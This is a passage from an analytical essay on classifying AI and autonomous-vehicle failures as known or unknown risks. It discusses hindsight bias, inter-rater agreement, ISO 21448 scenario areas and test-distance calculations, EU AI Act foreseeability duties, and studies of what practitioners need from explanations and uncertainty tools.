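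How foreseeable a failure seems also depends on how broadly someone describes it. Everyone knows that people cross roads in the wrong place, so the Tempe crash looks like negligence when described in those terms. It looks more like bad luck when the description includes the software relabeling a woman with a bicycle several times in four seconds and discarding her position each time, which far fewer people could have predicted. Similarly, any engineer knows that updates can have side effects, but this does not help them predict that a particular update will make a car drive past a school bus.

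Records made before a failure are the best protection against hindsight bias. The NTSB's criticism of Uber is convincing because the company had already trained its operators to expect jaywalkers. But someone who ranked hazards by the fleet's crash record would have worried mainly about rear-end collisions. In the 18 months before the fatal crash, the cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and none involved the test car hitting a pedestrian.

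Counting the feared failures that never happened would also help. The pneumonia researchers named pregnant women as another group that a neural network might endanger, although they had no evidence that it did. A long enough list of such worries will include something like almost any later failure, so finding a failure on the list is weak evidence of foresight unless the list was short or somebody acted on it.

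### Which failures become public

These four cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is, because each became public for a different reason. Federal investigators went to Tempe because someone had died. The law required Waymo to report its defect, and the regulator had opened its investigation after a media report. Good Morning America reported that cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded the incidents there, so a district without cameras would probably have counted fewer. The researchers who reported the pneumonia case were proposing a readable type of model, so they had less reason to publicise a case in which such a model misled a doctor.

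Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own records. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some it should have included, such as the fourth incident. A later search of about 481 million found no others as serious. That makes it less likely that similar incidents went unnoticed at Anthropic, but it is not evidence about companies that have not searched.

Incident records can badly distort the proportions of different types of error, because some types are noticed more often than others. Suppose a hospital's tool makes 100 errors that some doctor on the staff could recognise (unknown knowns) and 100 that nobody could. If the hospital notices 80 of the first group and five of the second, unknown knowns will make up 94% of its recorded errors but only half of the errors the tool made.

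Even a complete list of failures doesn't give a failure rate without a count of the occasions on which a failure could have happened. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, and how the company had first learned of each incident. Twelve citations would be a rate of 1% in 1,200 encounters but 0.01% in 120,000. Knowing how Waymo learned of each incident would show how much the number of known incidents depended on who was watching the cars.

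### Would two people choose the same cell?

Other readers could reasonably classify these cases differently. The Tempe crash could go in at least three cells, depending on whether the knower is the operator, the software or an engineer. If people choose different cells for the same incident, a count of incidents by cell depends on who classified them.

Researchers can measure this by having several people classify the same incidents independently. The share on which two people agree is a misleading measure, because they would sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

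κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people agree on 70 of 100 incidents, and each puts 60% of them under unknown knowns, 20% under unknown unknowns and 10% in each of the other two cells. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 42% of incidents. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.48, well below the raw agreement of 0.70.

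The instructions would have to specify the knower, the date and the exact gap, because changing any of these can change which cell applies. They would also have to specify which cell false beliefs belong in. Even this may not be enough when the knower is a language model, since Anthropic revised its view of what the models believed between its two accounts, within about two months.

High agreement among participants would show that the definitions are clear, but people who all know the outcome may share a hindsight bias. To measure that bias, researchers could give half the participants the full incident reports and the other half only the records that existed the day before each failure.

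## Safety standards, law and studies of practitioners

ISO 21448 is a voluntary standard for road vehicles that divides driving situations into known and unknown ones. Carmakers can use it to try to establish what is known before a failure happens, whereas investigators do so afterwards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) published it to replace a 2019 predecessor.

### Four areas of driving scenarios

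ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics, such as a broken sensor. The newer ISO 21448 deals with cars that are dangerous without any such fault, because the specification has a gap or the technology is not good enough. ISO calls the absence of unreasonable risk from these causes the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO 21448 covers everything from driver assistance to full automation, and its introduction identifies machine learning as an area where these causes matter.

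A weakness of this kind causes harm only when something triggers it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The weakness is poor recognition, and the circumstances that lead to the mistake are the "triggering condition". A test drive will not reveal the weakness if those circumstances never occur.

The standard sorts scenarios (short sequences of events on the road) by whether they are known and whether they make the car behave hazardously. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) sets out the resulting areas and the goals for the two hazardous ones. The examples below are invented.

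| Area | Example for an emergency braking system | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, not hazardous | A car stops ahead in daylight, and the system brakes correctly | Keep or enlarge this area |
| 2. Known, hazardous | The system brakes for a type of overhead sign that engineers know it misreads | Evaluate the risk and, if it is too high, change the system |
| 3. Unknown, hazardous | A reflection that nobody has thought of would make the system brake | Show through testing that the remaining risk is acceptable |
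| 4. Unknown, not hazardous | The system would handle an oddly shaped trailer that nobody has considered | No separate goal |

The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk, so one common scenario that kills people can matter more than a thousand rare ones that cause minor vehicle damage.

This table resembles the four cells of knowns and unknowns, but its second axis is hazard rather than awareness, so it has no place for an unknown known. In the Uber crash, the operators knew that people cross away from crosswalks, but the prediction software did not account for it. ISO 21448 has no separate area for a scenario that some of a company's staff know about and others do not. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the first axis of the 2019 version as the knowledge "one may have" in advance about a scenario's occurrence, which does not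 specify whose knowledge it is.

The hazard axis is useful because it lets a safety engineer ignore area 4, whereas the four cells treat all surprises alike. But a team may put a scenario in the wrong area. If the engineers wrongly believe that the car handles a listed scenario, they will record it in area 1 instead of area 2. This is Smithson's false conviction, and looking for new scenarios will not correct it.

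The boundary between hazardous and harmless behavior is also less clear than the table suggests. According to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), neither ISO 21448 nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behavior", although ISO 21448 uses the term frequently. A manufacturer can set physical limits for it, such as how hard and how long a car may brake without cause. The same car will have fewer hazardous scenarios under a loose limit than under a strict one.

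### Shrinking the hazardous areas

For known scenarios, engineers list the possible hazards and look for the weaknesses and triggering conditions behind them. If the risk is too high, they can improve a component, restrict where the system operates or have it hand control to the driver. They then test the sensors, the planning software, the brakes and steering, and the complete car. A scenario moves from area 2 to area 1 when a change lets the car handle it safely.

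Engineers search for unknown scenarios by driving on public roads, running long tests with fleets of cars, and varying the details of simulated scenarios systematically or at random. Each dangerous scenario they find moves from area 3 to area 2. Good exploration therefore makes the list of known hazards longer at first, so a manager who penalized a team for a long list would discourage the search.

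*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates part of this work. AI agents write unusual scenarios, a simulator runs them, and each weakness found counts as a move from area 3 to area 2. Developers can then add the scenario to the training of the software under test. This is a sensible use of the classification, but the number of discoveries does not show how many dangerous scenarios are left. A simulator also contains only the objects and physics built into it. Once developers have trained the software on a scenario, passing it is weaker evidence that the software can handle surprises.

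The 2022 edition added a chapter on the period after release. Manufacturers must define a monitoring process before they sell the car, because new hazards may be discovered and traffic rules or road conditions may change. In highly automated cars, a recorder may have to save the data when the car makes an emergency manoeuvre, the driver takes over unexpectedly, or the car abandons the trip and stops safely. These triggers will capture many unexpected events, but not a near miss that the car did not detect and the driver did not notice.

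### How much testing is enough?

ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The manufacturer must turn this into an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometres, and then into a validation target, a test result that would show that the car meets the criterion. The standard gives no general figure. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) counts 16 methods that the standard suggests for evaluating the remaining risk.

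Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's own example, an emergency braking system that sometimes brakes for no reason. The acceptance criterion is that it should do this no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. If people drive M kilometres a year and have A such collisions, the average distance between collisions is

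B = M / A

Suppose a country's drivers cover 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions. B is then 2 million km, so the acceptable rate is one unintended braking per 2 million km. If the test allows no unintended braking at all, the required distance is

τ = −ln(α) / R

where R is the acceptable rate and α is the largest tolerable chance that an unacceptable system passes. With α at 5%, τ is about 6 million km. This is the rule of three again, with kilometres in place of trials.

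If the car brakes without cause even once, it fails. The engineers cannot just keep driving to improve the average, because repeated extensions would give a bad system extra chances to pass. They may have to change the system and start again. Good systems can also fail. A system that brakes without cause once every 4 million km is twice as good as required, but has only a 22% chance of driving 6 million km without doing so. One that is ten times as good as required has a 74% chance.

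Manufacturers can shorten the test by arguing that most unintended braking is harmless. It causes a collision only if another vehicle is close behind and its driver cannot react in time. With a further factor for severity, the acceptable rate of unintended braking becomes

acceptable rate of braking = acceptable rate of harm / (P(exposed) × P(not controllable) × P(severe))

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose another vehicle is close behind in 20% of cases, its driver fails to react in time in 10% of those, and every resulting collision counts as severe. The acceptable rate rises to one unintended braking per 40,000 km, and the test shrinks from 6 million km to 120,000 km. But if the system makes most of its mistakes in dense traffic, the first figure might really be 60%, and the test should have been three times as long. Betschinske and colleagues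 warn that neglected dependencies of this sort can undermine the calculation.

The test distances become unmanageable when no driver is there to correct the car. If society accepted one death per 500 million km, the car would have to cover about 1.5 billion km without a death. For cars that drive themselves but can ask a person to take over, a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests about as much road testing as today's driver assistance systems get. Betschinske and colleagues point out that nobody could meet a target derived in the usual way. They reviewed ten ways to cut the testing and found that all had substantial shortcomings and none could fully replace road tests. This conclusion is more credible because the work was funded by Continental, a car parts supplier that would presumably benefit from shorter tests.

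The formula also assumes that the test routes sufficiently cover the hazardous scenarios a car will meet, including unknown ones. Nobody can check this against a list, so engineers have to argue that their test driving was representative. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, propose recording how often customers' cars encounter different scenarios, which would improve estimates of how common those scenarios are. But their method describes each drive using a fixed set of actions, such as following another car or changing lanes, so it could miss what was important about an event that doesn't fit those actions.

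### Uncertainty inside the safety argument

Engineers combine test results with other evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) propose that safety cases for systems with learned components should manage uncertainty explicitly. Traditional safety engineering assumes that a person can take over, that the system behaves predictably enough to test, and that engineers can describe its surroundings. An emergency braking system already violates the first assumption, because it must act faster than a person could.

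The paper opens with Rumsfeld's remark about known and unknown unknowns, but then divides a system's surroundings as ISO 21448 does, into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. The authors call the known safe states the safety envelope, S. If the car starts in S, emergency braking should leave it in S:

EB(S) ⊆ S

From this they derive a requirement for the neural network that interprets the camera images. For every state x in S,

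perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S)

where the right-hand side is the set of descriptions of the road that lead the controller to keep the car in S. Suppose the controller brakes in time as long as the network overestimates the distance to the next car by no more than two metres. The engineers can then test the network for that error, which says more about safety than its average accuracy does.

This connects the component to the whole car, but only for states that somebody has described as safe. Rueß and Burton acknowledge that engineers know very little about constructing such envelopes systematically, and they call parts of their own proposal sketchy and speculative. They also want the car to use uncertainty while driving, so that if its estimate of another vehicle's position is uncertain, it gathers more information before choosing how to brake. This would not help if the estimate were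 wrong but the car assigned it low uncertainty.

Burton continued this work with Herd. In *Complexity, uncertainty and the Safety of ML*, they distinguish uncertainty about the safety requirements, about the model's performance, and about the safety argument itself. Suppose a manufacturer requires a car to detect 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The requirement may be wrong, since the 0.1% the car is allowed to miss could be mostly people in wheelchairs. The measured detection rate may be higher than the true rate. And the safety argument may depend on an assumption, made without evidence, that the test images resemble the streets where the car will drive. A larger test set from the same streets would make the measured rate more precise but would not supply that evidence.

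Burton's 2023 talk *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, based on an article with Herd, treats the analysis of uncertainties in the safety argument as a separate step between constructing the argument and continuous assurance. It is still unclear what evidence would be enough. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) notes that machine learning researchers have produced many separate quality measures without establishing whether improving them would ever make a system acceptably safe. It predicts that safety arguments will rely on statistics about the remaining failures.

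### Explanations as evidence

Explanations can also form part of a safety argument. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, say they contribute to assurance, defined as justified confidence in a system. The paper lists eight groups outside the development team, including regulators, accident investigators, courts and insurers, compared with four communities in the stakeholder paper.

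They sort explanations by scope and timing. A global explanation covers the whole model, and a local one covers a single output. Someone may need an explanation before the output, alongside it or afterwards. For the X-ray tool, a regulator deciding on approval would want a global explanation in advance, a radiologist would want a local one with each image, and an investigator would want a local one after a patient was harmed. The radiologist and the investigator might look at the same heatmap, but only the radiologist could still use it to protect that patient.

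McDermid and colleagues also point out that these methods cannot show whether a feature should have affected the output. A heatmap, for example, may show only that the feature had a strong effect. The model gives the feature weight because that improved its results in training, and people chose the training data and decided which errors to tolerate. A safety argument therefore has to include the reasons for those human decisions. For the X-ray tool, somebody should explain why all the images came from one hospital, and a radiographer who read that explanation might think of the portable scanners. McDermid and colleagues based their account of why each group wants explanations on their own experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to test it.

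### The legal test of foreseeability

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 also divides risks by what people know. Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk systems, meaning the companies that put them on the market or into service under their own name. Providers must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. They must also evaluate the risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

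The Act does not define a reasonably foreseeable risk. The word "reasonably" suggests an objective test, based on what a careful provider would have foreseen rather than what a particular team thought of. The scanner mark is an unknown unknown for the X-ray tool's developers, but radiologists know what it means, and researchers have published examples of medical models that relied on similar cues. A court could well decide that a careful provider would have looked for it. A disease that no doctor had ever described would be much harder to call foreseeable.

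An objective test gives developers a reason to consult people with different knowledge, because they cannot defend themselves simply by saying they never thought of the risk. A court would apply the test with hindsight, so a provider's dated record of whom it consulted and what they said would be valuable evidence. Article 9 also limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information.

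Monitoring extends the duty to risks that nobody could have foreseen. Providers must collect data on how their systems perform after release and use it to evaluate other risks that may arise. Once a hospital reports the first false alarm caused by a scanner mark, the provider knows about the risk and must deal with it. ISO 21448 also relies on monitoring, but it requires manufacturers to show before release that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptably low. Article 9 requires testing against measures and thresholds set in advance, but has no separate requirement for unforeseeable risks.

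The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Amendments in 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. The X-ray tool would normally belong to the second group as a medical device. Article 9 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. Because the duty does not apply yet, no court has decided how much a careful provider should have foreseen under Article 9.

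### What practitioners ask for

Standards and laws describe what organisations should do. A smaller body of research looks at the people who would have to do it.

Suresh and colleagues based their classification of knowledge on published work and applied it to 58 papers about explanation systems or their users. They distinguish knowledge of machine learning, of the subject the data is about, and of the wider setting. They also divide people's needs into three levels. Long-term goals, such as understanding a model, depend on shorter-term objectives, such as correcting its errors or contesting a decision. These objectives depend on immediate tasks, such as judging whether one prediction is reliable. A task can serve several objectives. For example, spotting a mistake helps a developer who wants to repair the model and a patient who wants to challenge its output.

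This makes it easier to describe what a radiographer could contribute. She has practical knowledge of the scanner but no knowledge of neural networks, yet she can help correct the model. Other schemes tend to reserve that objective for developers. In the survey, 23 papers described people with practical knowledge of machine learning and 15 described people with formal knowledge. Only two mentioned personal knowledge, such as a researcher's intuition. These figures show what researchers write about, which may differ from what practitioners know.

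Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them for military or intelligence work. The interviews lasted 23 minutes on average. All but two participants had worked in more than one role, which is a problem for schemes that assign each person to one group. The table lists some of the needs that the researchers recorded for different roles.

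| Role | What the role needs |
|---|---|
| Legal work | The system's biases, assumptions and limits; a chance to "look under the hood" |
| Procurement | What data trained the model, and whether it suits the data in actual use |
| Development | Realistic use cases; a chance to change the inputs and watch the outputs |
| Training users | Many borderline cases, and ways to tell when a situation is getting close to one |
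| Evaluation | Access to the developers when the system does something bizarre |
| Use | A chance to explore the system; new explanations when the data or conditions change |

The stakeholder paper had developers looking inside a system and ethicists, including lawyers, looking at its results. Here, lawyers need to examine the system's internal workings, while developers need to try different inputs and observe the outputs.

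Hoffman and colleagues had expected everyone to want explanations, and better ones than they were getting. Only three participants explicitly said they wanted to know how the AI works, and four said they did not need the technical details. Many preferred to "poke around" in the system or talk to an engineer they trusted. People wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. In terms of the four cells, they were asking for known unknowns and access to people who might know about the rest.

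The interviews are good evidence that job titles poorly predict what people want explained. They are weaker evidence about any single role, because 18 people are too few to represent so many roles. The researchers also recorded what people said they needed, but not whether getting it helped them find a failure or make a better decision.

### A taxonomy for robots

*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a classification with practitioners. It presents a taxonomy of uncertainty for robots that change their own behaviour during operation, and a tool that uses the taxonomy. The taxonomy draws on a survey of practitioners who worked with four real robotic systems, including a laptop disassembly robot and an autonomous ship, and on the output of language models, which practitioners checked.

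The taxonomy describes each entry along 12 dimensions, including whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic, when in development it arises, how severe it is and whether it spreads to other components. For example, if a datasheet lists a distance sensor as accurate to within 0.5 mm, the taxonomy classes the uncertainty as epistemic because the engineers do not know exactly how the sensor behaves. Valdenegro-Toro classed the variation between readings of a ruler as aleatoric. Both classifications can be right, since a sensor may have a fixed error that engineers could measure as well as random variation that they could not remove, but a single tolerance figure does not separate the two.

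Some of the other labels are harder to defend. The taxonomy lists "intuition" as a method of finding uncertainty and assigns it moderate risk, short duration and an ethical concern with bias. But an engineer's intuition could reveal a severe and permanent problem unrelated to bias. These labels seem to describe typical cases, and an engineer who relied on them might look for uncertainty in too few places.

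The tool lets an engineer enter a robot's requirements and ask a language model about possible uncertainties. The model must classify its answer along the 12 dimensions and give a reason for each label. The engineer can then improve the answer by scoring its parts, adding examples or pointing to a relevant entry in the taxonomy.

Sixteen industry practitioners and researchers from the project tried the tool, four for each robotic system. Each had a 15-minute introduction, 40 minutes with the tool and five minutes for a questionnaire, which asked them to rate the tool out of 5.

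| Feature | Average rating | Ratings of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Structured prompts | 4.25 | 14 of 16 |
| Ease of understanding | 3.88 | 12 of 16 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.75 | 10 of 16 |
| Improving answers with examples | 3.69 | 9 of 16 |
| Improving answers with scores | 3.62 | 10 of 16 |
| The language model's answers | 3.56 | 8 of 16 |
| Improving answers with the taxonomy | 3.38 | 7 of 16 |

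Participants rated the taxonomy feature lowest. Some had trouble choosing the relevant entry, and the language model sometimes explained the taxonomy instead of improving its answer. With only 16 people, the differences between the three ways of improving answers could easily be due to chance. Fifteen minutes is also very little time to learn 12 dimensions.

The taxonomy may have been useful despite its low rating. The prompts that people liked best told the model to organise its answers by the taxonomy's 12 dimensions, which may be part of why people liked them. Because everyone used the same version, the study cannot separate the taxonomy's effect from that of the prompts. It also measured opinions, not how many real problems people found or whether they found any they would otherwise have missed.

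None of these studies compares teams that use a classification of knowns and unknowns with teams that do not. Sartaj and colleagues came closest, since they had practitioners, real robots and a working tool. They could have given half the participants a version of the tool without the 12 dimensions and asked independent engineers to count the genuine hazards each half found.
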